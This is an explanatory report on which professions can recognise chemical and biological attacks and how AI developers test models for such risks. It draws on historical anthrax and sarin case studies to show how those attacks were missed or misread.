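# Who can recognise chemical and biological threats, and who tests AI models for them

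## Who recognises a chemical or biological threat, and what it takes

Chemical weapons poison people, while biological weapons infect them or expose them to a toxin made by a living organism. Attacks with either are rare, and most doctors and scientists never encounter one. Fairly few people can therefore recognise such an attack, and they belong to professions that seldom work together.

Companies that build large AI models now also need to be able to recognise chemical and biological threats. Before they release a model, they try to find out whether it could help someone cause chemical or biological harm. They rely heavily on human experts, who question the model and judge its replies. A person or body that makes this judgement is called an evaluator. This raises the questions of who could recognise a chemical or biological threat and whether those people test AI models.

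"Recognising a threat" can mean three different things. A doctor recognises that a poison or an infection, and not a stroke, explains the patient on the trolley. An epidemiologist, who studies how disease moves through a population, recognises that somebody caused an outbreak on purpose. A chemist or microbiologist recognises that a text, a plan or an AI model's answer would help someone do harm. Skill at one of these tasks carries over only partly to the others, because the professions learn different things. In outline, and with plenty of individual exceptions:

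| Profession | Where it meets a threat | Ordinary training includes | Ordinary training usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | The living patient, in the first minutes or hours | Common and dangerous poisonings and infections | Who or what lay behind the exposure |
| Medical toxicologists | The patient, often through a poison centre | All classes of poison, in the US including warfare agents | Whether a written method of production would work |
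| Pathologists | The body, or a tissue sample | Causes of death and the marks they leave | Rare agents outside routine tests |
| Epidemiologists | The outbreak | Finding cases, tracing a source | Naming a culprit |
| Microbiologists | The sample, or a text about a pathogen | Growing and identifying organisms | Chemical agents, signs at the bedside |
| Synthetic chemists | A text or plan about a chemical | Making compounds and seeing why a reaction fails | Symptoms and treatment |
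| Weapons inspectors | A declared site or an alleged attack | Sampling, custody of evidence, treaty rules | The first hours of patient care |
| Intelligence analysts | A warning before the event, a report after it | Weighing sources and intentions | Laboratory practice, unless they began as scientists |

### The patient

When a poisoned patient arrives, doctors rarely know which poison is responsible. According to *Acute drug intoxication* (2025), emergency diagnosis relies mainly on the history, the suspected dose and a careful examination, and basic blood tests take priority over tests to identify the drug. Substances that act on the body in the same way produce much the same signs, so doctors look for a toxidrome, a group of signs that together point to one class of poison. *Algal-dromes* (2026) gives the familiar example of opioid overdose, which causes clouded consciousness, weak breathing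 and pinpoint pupils. A doctor who sees those signs together can give the antidote without knowing which opioid the patient took.

A nerve agent is a chemical weapon that blocks the enzyme acetylcholinesterase, so nerve signals to muscles and glands do not stop. The patient sweats and drools, the pupils shrink, and the muscles twitch and then weaken. Doctors call this pattern the cholinergic toxidrome. Some insecticides also cause it because they block the same enzyme. Doctors can tell from the symptoms what to treat, but not whether the patient was exposed to a nerve agent or an insecticide.

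The patterns of signs are also not always clear, and *Management of the critically poisoned patient* (2009) gives several examples. Stimulants and anticholinergic drugs produce very similar signs, except that stimulants make the patient sweat and anticholinergics leave the skin dry. A patient who already takes beta blockers may not develop the racing heart that either would normally cause. Meperidine, unlike most opioids, does not shrink the pupils.

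Doctors' training reflects what they are likely to see. A German syllabus for internists who train in emergency departments, *Clinical acute and emergency medicine curriculum* (2024), focuses on the most common and most dangerous poisonings, including the toxidromes of stimulants, anticholinergics, opiates and serotonin-raising drugs, along with pupil signs, decontamination and the role of poison centres. Medical toxicologists study a much wider range. *The 2021 Core Content of Medical Toxicology* (Hendrickson, Bania and colleagues, 2021) sets out what the US certifying examination covers. Under agents of warfare and terrorism, it lists chemical agents (nerve and blister agents) and biological ones (bacteria, viruses and toxins). On paper, medical toxicologists are therefore the clinicians best prepared for a chemical attack, but the profession is small. Hendrickson and colleagues describe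 a shortage, with 25–33% of US fellowship posts unfilled and many hospitals without a toxicologist to consult.

General medical education covers biological agents to some extent. In 2001 an expert panel of the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended that students learn about the main biological agents and the general classes of chemicals, according to Nofal, AlFayyad and colleagues (2021) in *Knowledge and preparedness of healthcare providers towards bioterrorism*. But when they surveyed 1,030 emergency and laboratory staff in Riyadh, 79.4% had no earlier training in the subject.

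### Minutes or days

Chemical injury can follow exposure within minutes to hours, according to *Radiation and Chemical Program Research for Multi-Utility and Repurposed Countermeasures* (2024), a review from US health agencies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a screen that can identify up to 150 chemicals in blood and urine, but in a mass-casualty event, preparing and analysing the samples would take too long to guide treatment. Clinicians therefore have to recognise the toxidrome, the pattern of signs and symptoms typical of a class of poisons, and use laboratory results to confirm it afterwards.

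With infection, the order of difficulty is reversed. A laboratory usually has time to identify the organism, but the patient's symptoms often give doctors little reason to ask for the right test. Nofal and colleagues point out that many of the agents begin with a flu-like illness. If nobody announces the release, recognition may come only after the incubation period (the gap between infection and first symptoms), or weeks after the event. By then the victims may have gone home to different towns and seen different doctors. A chemical can contaminate a rescuer or a ward but does not multiply, whereas smallpox and plague also spread from person to person. Late recognition of these diseases therefore means further cases among people who were nowhere near the release.

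Some agents don't fit this division neatly. The effects of blister agents can take hours to appear. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium and counts as a biological agent, but it poisons its victims and does not spread between them.

### Why a competent doctor looks elsewhere

Rarity itself makes a poisoning hard to recognise. Suppose that one in a million patients who arrive collapsed at emergency departments has a certain poisoning, and that its signs appear in all of these patients but in only one in 1,000 of the others. Among a billion collapsed patients, 1,000 would have the poisoning and show the signs, but about a million others would show them too. Although the signs are 1,000 times likelier with this poisoning than without it, a patient who shows them has only about a one in 1,000 chance of having it.

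The same sum has a shorter form:

odds after the signs = odds before the signs × likelihood ratio

Here the odds before considering the signs are 1 to 999,999. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the signs are under one explanation than under the others, is 1,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. A competent doctor considers other explanations first, and is right to do so 999 times out of 1,000. The remaining case is a miss, a real threat that someone judged harmless. A doctor who called the police for every such patient would avoid the miss but raise 999 false alarms.

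Suppose a second patient then arrives from the same address with the same signs. If the rare poison struck the first patient, the chance of a second case might be one in two. If the first patient had an ordinary illness, it might be one in 1,000. The new likelihood ratio is therefore 500, which raises the odds of the rare poison from 1:1,000 to 1:2, a probability of one in three. This result depends heavily on which ordinary causes the doctor has in mind, because bad food, a faulty heater or a pesticide can also strike two people at once. If such causes raise the chance of a second case without the rare poison to one in 20, the ratio drops to 10 and the probability to about one in 100.

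A warning raises the probability a doctor starts from before examining the patient. Suppose someone tells the doctor that the poison is in circulation nearby, and the starting probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000. The same signs in a single patient now give a probability of poisoning of about one in two, even though the doctor is no more skilled than before.

The right response depends on more than the probability of an attack. A doctor can treat a toxidrome without believing there was an attack, and gloves or an extra blood sample are cheap enough to make sense even when the chance of one is 1 in 1,000.

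### The outbreak or event

*Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) gives real figures for deliberate outbreaks to compare with the invented ones. It reviews 1,099 investigations from 1988 to 1999 by the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the CDC's corps of field investigators. It lists six outbreaks in which investigators considered deliberate use, including one in Oregon in 1984 that was added because its cause came to light later. The Oregon outbreak and a case of contaminated pastries in a Texas hospital laboratory proved deliberate. The 1988–1999 investigations therefore include one established case in about 1,100, plus one in New Hampshire where nobody could rule out deliberate use. The true share could be higher, because investigators may have mistaken a deliberate outbreak for a natural one, and in 41 investigations nobody identified the cause.

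Ashford and colleagues advise that a single case of a disease such as anthrax or plague should suggest intentional or accidental exposure. But agents with bioterrorism potential caused 44 of the outbreaks in their own data, and investigators ultimately attributed none of these to bioterrorism. Ten of the eleven plague investigations, for instance, took place in parts of the United States where animals carry the disease. The advice makes sense as a reason to investigate, but much less as a prediction of the cause.

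Epidemiologists are not usually the first to see an outbreak, either. Clinicians and hospital infection-control staff reported 36.3% of the outbreaks, which is probably an underestimate, since many reports from health departments must have started with a doctor's call. In the six suspicious investigations, the time between the first case and the local authority recognising a problem ranged from 0 to 26 days. Recognising the event depends on someone first recognising the patients, and then on someone seeing that patients in different places are part of the same event.

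According to *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems* (2022), epidemiologists start by assuming that a disease arose naturally, so they do not normally ask who might have caused it. Microbial forensics, a much smaller field, does investigate who was responsible, and compares organisms below the strain level to trace their source. Checklists exist for telling deliberate outbreaks from natural ones, but *Converging and emerging threats to health security* (2017) describes them as little known in public health and poor at identifying past unnatural outbreaks. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* (2020) adds that their designers chose and weighted the criteria using past events whose origin they already knew. The checklists may raise awareness, but they cannot establish an outbreak's origin on their own.

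Natural outbreaks are more common than attacks, so it is sensible to start by assuming that an outbreak is natural, and abandoning that assumption can also do harm. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, note that outbreaks of unclear origin invite speculation about an attack, especially in conflict zones. A false alarm there can lead one state to accuse another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has its own inspectors to investigate alleged chemical attacks. Biological weapons have no comparable standing inspectorate, but the UN Secretary-General can call on experts to investigate allegations of their use. Intelligence analysts may have a warning that would change how likely everyone else thinks an attack is, but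 it is often classified, which means the law restricts it to people with a security clearance.

### The text, the plan and the answer

The third task is to judge a piece of writing, with no patient or sample to examine. The judge must decide whether what it describes would work and whether it gives the reader anything that a textbook would not. An emergency doctor who could recognise nerve-agent poisoning on sight may not know whether a described reaction would work, while a synthetic chemist who has never seen a poisoned patient may immediately see why it would fail.

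Some of the chemist's expertise is tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that written instructions do not convey, such as recognising when a mixture has turned the wrong colour. Without it, a novice who has only the text can get stuck, and an experienced reader can see where that would happen.

Most of the relevant science is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate work and deliberate harm. Virologists need it for vaccines and toxicologists for antidotes, so the subject of a question is weak evidence of its purpose. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms, but it kept barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A month later, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose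 use of its models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Professional standing is therefore not enough to establish a user's purpose either. For a later version of the model, the company separates users by vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is for everyone, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations.

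An expert who explains exactly why a dangerous plan would fail also explains how to fix it. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep their best evidence private, which makes their conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

AI developers have their own terms for work on this third task. Red teaming is testing in which people act as misusers to find out what a model would provide. Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. An expert baseline is the score human specialists reach on a test, which developers compare with the model's score. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

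Two thresholds recur in those reports, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) defines both. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. The thresholds belong to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) has revised repeatedly. The May 2026 revision changed the threshold for novel weapons.

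Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, but judged that it does not reach CB-2. In November 2026, it made the same judgment about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgment but complained that such decisions are based on impressions and that outsiders can't tell what result would have led to a different one.

The reliability of an evaluator's impressions depends on their expertise. One of Anthropic's reasons for the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 was that the model makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. In red teaming, users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. An evaluator without the right background can therefore credit the model with a plan that would fail, or overlook a correct step whose importance only a specialist would see.

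## Case reports: biological attacks and releases that were missed or misread

There are good records of how people misread four biological events between 1979 and 2001: an accident at a Soviet military laboratory, two attacks by religious groups, and the anthrax letters in the United States. In most of these cases, doctors or laboratories identified the disease correctly, but the explanation of where it came from was wrong.

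Three of the four cases involve anthrax, a disease of grazing animals caused by the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*. People can catch it through the skin (cutaneous anthrax), by eating infected meat (gastrointestinal anthrax) or by breathing in spores, the bacterium's dormant form (inhalational anthrax). The route of infection is a clue to the source. Farm workers and people who eat sick livestock get the skin or gut form. Inhalational anthrax used to occur among mill workers who handled contaminated wool and hides, so a cluster of cases among people who don't do such work suggests that something else put spores into the air.

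### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began to die after short illnesses with fever, cough and breathlessness. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, and a laboratory confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Local doctors therefore identified the disease within a week, but how it had reached the victims was later disputed.

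Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had the best evidence. In *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) describe bleeding and dead tissue in the chest lymph nodes, which drain the lungs, consistently across 42 autopsies. The evidence from the gut was more ambiguous. In 39 bodies the gut wall had bleeding lesions, which a pathologist who expected contaminated meat to be the cause might have taken as confirmation, but the lymph nodes that drain the gut were inflamed in only nine. The pathologists concluded that the bacteria had entered through the lungs and then spread to the gut in the blood.

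Soviet officials gave a different account. Articles in Soviet journals in 1980 attributed the outbreak to contaminated meat and contact with sick animals. Two Soviet physicians brought the full version to the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 gastrointestinal and 17 cutaneous, and 64 deaths, all in the gastrointestinal group. Most of the victims were men, which was awkward for this account, but the Soviet side explained that the male head of a household got the largest portion of meat. One of the physicians, Nikiforov, said he had seen 100 to 120 cases of gastrointestinal anthrax before Sverdlovsk and that every patient had died. He found it unusual that 15 of the 79 had survived, but he did not give up the diagnosis.

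Western opinion was divided. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects 32 declassified documents that trace the American side. In October 1979 the CIA treated a laboratory accident as one possible explanation of émigré rumours. By early 1980 analysts had matched the rumours to satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, and they considered the case for an accidental release compelling. The CIA then asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He had doubts, because much of it was second-hand and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies also accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson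 called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

The analysts were right about the accident but got much else wrong. They believed that inhalational anthrax always appeared within days of exposure, so they could not explain why deaths continued for nearly two months, and supposed that later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. They also reported an explosion, repeated estimates of up to 2,000 deaths, and wrote that the military had handled the outbreak almost alone. People from the Soviet programme later blamed the accident on a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

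The official account held for 13 years. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president and formerly the region's Communist Party chief, said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause, but he gave no details. The scientific evidence that corrected the account came from autopsy findings and from two visits to the city in 1992 and 1993 by Meselson's team, which included Olga Yampolskaya, a doctor who had treated the victims. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) describe their method in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They did not have the hospital records, which local officials said the KGB had confiscated, so they started from a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead to learn where each person had been in early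 April.

They then mapped the victims. For 66 patients they knew both home and workplace, and 60 of these fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Five men lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes for army reservists at the base next door, starting on Monday 2 April. Between that morning and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, which dated the release to that day. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km away. The sheep and the people had fallen ill at nearly the same time, which is hard to reconcile with an animal outbreak that later spread to people through meat. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, which explains why the deaths continued for so long.

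The case and death counts remain slightly uncertain. Meselson and colleagues list 77 patients, of whom 66 died. They reached 66 by taking the 68 names, removing three whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and adding one unidentified man. The official account gives fewer deaths (64) but more cases (96). Grinberg, Abramova and colleagues, in *Quantitative pathology of inhalational anthrax I*, later analysed 41 documented cases, not 42. Nobody has explained why no inhalational patient was younger than 24. Meselson's team estimated that the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the treaty banning biological weapons allows. American weapons specialists thought it must have been far larger. The Russian defence ministry was still denying responsibility in 1998.

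### The Dalles, 1984

In September 1984, people in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,000, began falling ill with diarrhoea, fever and cramps. Laboratories found *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and local, state and federal epidemiologists investigated together. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997) reports 751 cases in two waves, from 9 to 18 September and from 19 September to 10 October.

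Most of the patients had eaten or worked at ten restaurants. Eight of these had a salad bar, compared with three of the other 28 restaurants in town, and people who ate from the salad bars were much more likely to fall ill. The investigators then looked for a link between the salad bars, but the suspect foods differed from one restaurant to the next, and no supplier, ingredient or water source was common to all ten.

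The team considered deliberate contamination early on but rejected it for reasons that were individually sensible. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand. The police found no disgruntled employee or convincing motive, and nobody had reported odd behaviour at a salad bar. To cause the pattern of illness, a saboteur would have had to return several times over a few weeks, risking discovery each time. Some restaurant staff had fallen ill before the customers, which pointed towards infected food handlers. The investigators knew of no earlier attack of this kind and were aware that many thorough investigations never find a source. They concluded that food handlers had probably spread the infection, but could not say how it had started.

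Others in Oregon suspected the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in a bitter dispute with the county over land and elections. In February 1985 Jim Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused the commune in a speech in the House of Representatives. Many local people were hostile enough to the commune that they would have believed the charge whether or not it was true. Weaver turned out to be right, but he had no direct evidence, and an epidemiologist who accepted the charge because of his speech or local suspicion would have been guessing.

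The error lasted about a year. Epidemiologists had identified the right places and foods, but investigators learned the cause only after the commune's leader fell out with several aides in September 1985 and publicly accused them of crimes that included the poisoning. Criminal investigators then searched the commune and found in its laboratory a salmonella strain that tests could not distinguish from the one in the outbreak. Members admitted that they had wanted to keep voters at home during a county election.

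The full medical account did not appear until 1997, in part because the investigators feared imitators. Their caution was reasonable, but it meant that for more than a decade, epidemiologists who wondered whether such an attack had ever happened could not read about this one in a major journal.

### Kameido, 1993

On 29 June 1993, five residents of Kameido, a district in eastern Tokyo, complained to environmental health officials about a foul smell. The officials traced it to the eight-storey headquarters of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group. By the next day they had 41 complaints, some from people who had lost their appetite, felt sick or vomited. On 1 July, neighbours saw mist coming from a structure on the roof, and officials received 118 complaints. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs what the officials did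 next.

The group refused to let officials inspect the building. The officials checked the surroundings, took air samples, and collected and refrigerated some of the dark fluid that had settled on the outside wall, but nobody tested it for microbes. They found a nuisance but no evident risk to health. Local pressure forced the group to stop on 2 July and agree to leave, and when officials got inside on 16 July, the equipment was gone. Nobody looked for anthrax among the residents either, and they had no reason to, because the residents had complained of short-lived nausea and loss of appetite, which are not typical of the disease.

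The police already suspected Aum Shinrikyo of abducting former members and critics, though they lacked strong evidence. The complaint about the smell had gone to a different authority that handled odours. Even an official who knew of the suspected abductions would have had little reason to think of anthrax, because kidnapping is not usually a sign that a group is working with bacteria.

In March 1995 the group killed commuters on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, and the police investigation that followed uncovered its work with biological agents. The public did not learn what had happened at Kameido until 23 May 1996, nearly three years after the event, when the group's founder, Shoko Asahara, appeared in court. In November 1999, after long negotiations, the local authority released the only remaining tube of fluid for testing. A laboratory in Arizona grew *B. anthracis* from it.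 All 48 colonies examined matched a strain that Japanese vets use to vaccinate livestock, which agreed with testimony from members of the group.

The investigators also looked for patients. In 1999 they telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities that served the area of the complaints, and none remembered a case of anthrax or an unexplained severe lung illness. Because the survey relied on memories six years old, the strain is a better reason to believe that nobody caught anthrax, as it is generally harmless to people with healthy immune systems. The Kameido release therefore went unrecognised but had no known victims. This account may still be incomplete, because according to *Anthrax revisited*, only part of the Japanese evidence on the group's programme has become public.

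### The anthrax letters, 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media companies and two senators. *Bioterrorism* (Chopra, Conde-Green and colleagues, 2011) reports that 22 people fell ill, 11 of them with inhalational anthrax, and five died. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* gives an interim count, up to 2 November, of 10 inhalational and 12 cutaneous cases, also 22 in total.

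The first patient whose illness doctors recognised was a 63-year-old photo editor in Florida. He arrived at a hospital early on 2 October, feverish, vomiting and confused, and the staff suspected meningitis. His spinal fluid contained large rod-shaped bacteria that do not normally cause meningitis. Larry Bush, an infectious-disease specialist, saw them and suspected anthrax. Laboratories confirmed it by 4 October, and the patient died on 5 October.

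Bush identified the disease within hours, but the authorities took longer to recognise the attack. On 4 October Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, described the illness as an isolated case and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream in North Carolina. The natural explanation was abandoned only after investigators found spores in the man's office a few days later. A colleague from the mailroom had been in another hospital since 1 October, where doctors were treating him for pneumonia. He also had inhalational anthrax, and he survived.

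Other patients had fallen ill before the news from Florida. In New York, doctors treated a seven-month-old boy for a spider bite after he visited his mother's office at a television network. They diagnosed anthrax about two weeks later, after another network announced a case. In New Jersey, a mail-sorting centre handled the first letters on 18 September and more on 9 October. Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, count six patients there, four with cutaneous anthrax and two with inhalational anthrax. None died. The centre closed only when tests confirmed cutaneous anthrax in a postal worker, about a month after the first letters passed through.

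The worst misses happened in and around Washington, after anthrax had become national news. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* reports that the city's main sorting centre processed a contaminated letter on 12 October and that staff in a Senate office opened it on 15 October. Officials did not expect workers who had handled only sealed mail to be in danger. Late on 19 October, a hospital in Virginia admitted one of the centre's employees with suspected inhalational anthrax. He worked in a part of the building that had not processed the letter.

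Two of his colleagues died. One, aged 55, saw a doctor on 18 October, who thought he had a virus. On 21 October he called an ambulance, told the operator that he suspected anthrax and described an incident with powder at work. He died that day. The other, aged 47, went to a hospital in Maryland early on 21 October with vomiting and sweating. The staff treated him for what looked like a stomach illness and sent him home, and he died the next day. By then the Virginia hospital had suspected anthrax in a man from the same workplace for more than 24 hours.

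Inhalational anthrax begins with cough, fever and fatigue (*Inhalational anthrax*, 2008). In Florida, Bush had almost no reason to expect anthrax, but he had a finding that is very rare in other illnesses. The Washington doctors who sent the postal workers home had only vague symptoms to go on. Knowing that spores had escaped in a particular building and that the patient worked there could have changed their minds.

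### How the causes of error compare

Each case was missed or misread for at least two of three reasons: people lacked training, a deliberate or military cause seemed unlikely at the outset, or somebody withheld information or failed to pass it on.

| Case | Lack of training or experience | Low starting probability | Withheld or missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Minor: local doctors knew the disease within a week | Some: anthrax already occurred in local livestock | Decisive: the KGB took the records and the state kept investigators out |
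| The Dalles | Minor: the investigators were outbreak specialists | Decisive: they knew of no precedent | Large: the culprits kept silent for a year |
| Kameido | Some: the officials dealt with nuisances, not infections | Decisive: bad smells have many ordinary causes | Large: the group refused entry |
| Letters, before 4 October | Large: few doctors had ever seen anthrax | Decisive | None that doctors could have obtained |
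| Letters, Washington | Some | Small by then, except for postal workers | Decisive: the link to the workplace came too late |

Better training would have changed very little in Sverdlovsk. Abramova and Grinberg already had the skill, and more study could not have made up for the tissue samples that foreign scientists lacked. The investigators in The Dalles could have known every sign of sabotage and still reasonably preferred another explanation. The case for training is strongest for the patients of September and early October 2001. Chopra and colleagues note that most local practitioners had never seen inhalational anthrax, and a doctor who does not know what cutaneous anthrax looks like will not test for it. American medical schools and health agencies expanded such training after 2001.

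The factors under these headings also affect one another. The starting probability people assign to an attack or release depends partly on what they have heard about earlier ones, so secrecy about one incident makes the next seem less likely. The reasons information was not shared also varied. The Soviet state concealed an accident, and the two religious groups concealed crimes. In Washington nobody concealed anything, but one hospital's suspicion did not reach in time another hospital that needed it. Less government secrecy might have helped in Sverdlovsk, but it would not have helped the postal workers, who needed a faster warning.

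More expertise did not always lead to the right explanation. Meselson knew far more biology than most of the officials who disagreed with him about the Sverdlovsk accident, yet for years he gave more credence to the wrong explanation. He wanted evidence he could check, while the intelligence analysts were willing to add up many weak signs. Their method gave the right answer about Sverdlovsk, but the same agencies were wrong about yellow rain.

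### What four cases can and cannot prove

These reports show that such errors happen and, in detail, how each one came about. They cannot provide an error rate, because that requires a denominator, the total number of occasions on which somebody could have made the error. Many people around Washington must have seen a doctor in October 2001 with a fever or an upset stomach, and "a virus" was the right diagnosis for nearly all of them, but nobody wrote up those cases. For outbreaks, the review by Ashford and colleagues supplies a rough denominator. It shows that investigators who rejected sabotage were almost always correct, which makes the Oregon investigators' mistake look more reasonable.

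Correct recognitions are also under-reported. Bush's diagnosis became famous because it was the first sign of a national emergency. A doctor who suspects anthrax, orders a test and gets a negative result has done equally good work, but journals don't publish such cases. The record of misses is incomplete too. The Dalles came to light because the culprits quarrelled, Kameido because the group went on to commit a much worse crime, and Sverdlovsk in large part because the Soviet Union collapsed. Without a later event of this kind, a missed attack or release would still be recorded as a natural outbreak or a bad smell. The four known misses in 22 years could therefore be nearly all that occurred or only some of them.

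Hindsight makes the cases that did come to light look easier to recognise than they were. Several contaminated salad bars with no common supplier now suggest deliberate poisoning, but in 1984 they looked like one more outbreak with an untraceable source. Testing the tube in the Tokyo refrigerator seems obvious only to a reader who knows what was in it. Participants' memories may also shift. In 1994 Meselson and his co-authors wrote that after the 1988 meetings they had thought the Soviet explanation plausible but short of evidence. That is more guarded than what Wampler and Blanton report him telling the Senate in 1989.

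A fairer way to judge the people involved would be to give other specialists the same evidence, mixed with files from ordinary outbreaks, without telling them how any of the cases turned out. The case reports do not include such a comparison, so they do not show whether another competent team would have done better.

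## Case reports: nerve-agent poisonings and how they were identified

In the biological cases, doctors and laboratories usually identified the disease within days, and most errors were about its source. A nerve agent can stop a person breathing within minutes, so doctors have to start treatment before a laboratory can identify the poison. There are detailed accounts of nerve-agent poisonings in Japan in 1994 and 1995, England in 2018 and Russia in 2020.

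Doctors and laboratories identify a nerve agent in stages. The doctor first looks for the cholinergic toxidrome at the bedside. A blood test then shows whether something has blocked the patient's cholinesterase enzymes. If so, the likely cause is an organophosphate, one of a family of chemicals that includes nerve agents and many insecticides. In the report of a British public inquiry, *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, Hughes (2025) calls such a result an indicator of a nerve agent but not a definitive one. To name the agent, a specialist laboratory has to search the patient's samples for traces of particular known chemicals.

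### Matsumoto, 1994

On the night of 27 June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Kameido release, spread sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) counts about 600 poisoned residents and rescue workers, of whom 58 were admitted to hospital and seven died. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives a later count of eight deaths and about 660 injuries. *Sarin experiences in Japan* (Yanagisawa, Morita and Nakajima, 2006) reports that four of the victims died instantly when they stopped breathing. According to *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* (2005), all seven people in the 1995 death count died outside hospital, so doctors' bedside observations came from patients who had survived the first minutes.

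*Eighteen cases exposed to sarin in Matsumoto, Japan* (Suzuki, Kohno and colleagues, 1997) describes 46 people who came to one hospital over two days with dim vision, painful eyes, vomiting, breathlessness and headaches. The hospital admitted 18 of them, 17 of whom had low cholinesterase activity. *Clinical features on nerve gas terrorism in Matsumoto* (Okudera) reports that pinpoint pupils were the most common finding across Matsumoto. These signs and blood results were enough to suggest an organophosphate, but in a quiet residential street an insecticide was a far more ordinary explanation than a nerve agent.

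Police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help and whose wife was among the most gravely ill. They searched his house and found chemicals, and newspapers treated him as the likely culprit, theorising that he had produced the gas by mixing them. The authorities announced on 3 July that the poison was sarin, but Kono remained under suspicion until the attack in Tokyo the following March turned attention to Aum Shinrikyo. As in The Dalles, investigators identified the agent correctly but were wrong about its source, and this time the mistake harmed Kono, who was himself a victim.

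### Tokyo, 1995

At about 8 a.m. on 20 March 1995, members of the group released sarin in trains on three Tokyo subway lines. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*, an interview with Tetsu Okumura, who was working in the emergency room at St. Luke's International Hospital. Earlier counts give 12 or 13 deaths.

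*The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998) reports that the first call reached ambulance control at 8:09. Within an hour, calls had come from 15 stations, and control sent crews to each without realising that all the calls had the same cause. At 8:16 the fire department told St. Luke's that there had been an explosion on the subway. Patients soon arrived who could not breathe or whose eyes hurt. Smoke from an explosion could explain both complaints, but it would not shrink the pupils, which is the first effect of a low exposure to sarin.

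About two hours after the release, the fire department wrongly identified the poison as acetonitrile, an industrial solvent. The police had meanwhile collected specimens and objects left at the stations, and at around 11 a.m. their laboratory matched a sample to the entry for sarin in an American chemical database. This was about three hours after the attack, compared with six days in Matsumoto. The police did not tell the hospitals or the fire department directly, and both learned of the result from the television news.

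Doctors who had treated the Matsumoto victims also recognised the symptoms from the news coverage and contacted hospitals in Tokyo to share what they had learned. Okumura and colleagues do not mention this help in their article on the emergency services, so it is hard to tell how much sooner any hospital began the right treatment because of it.

While the cause was unknown, ambulance crews wore ordinary work clothes and drove with the windows shut, and 135 of the 1,364 crew members developed symptoms, mostly while transporting patients. The service in effect learned from these illnesses that patients were carrying the poison on their clothes, and control then ordered crews to open the windows.

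Okumura and colleagues blame poor communication more than poor medical care. Each organisation held its own disaster drills, but they never practised together. Japan had only two poison information centres and no independent hospital departments of clinical toxicology. Okumura's team wanted the poison centres to collect information about the cause and its treatment and send it quickly to everyone involved. This would not have identified sarin any sooner, but hospitals would not have had to rely on television for the news.

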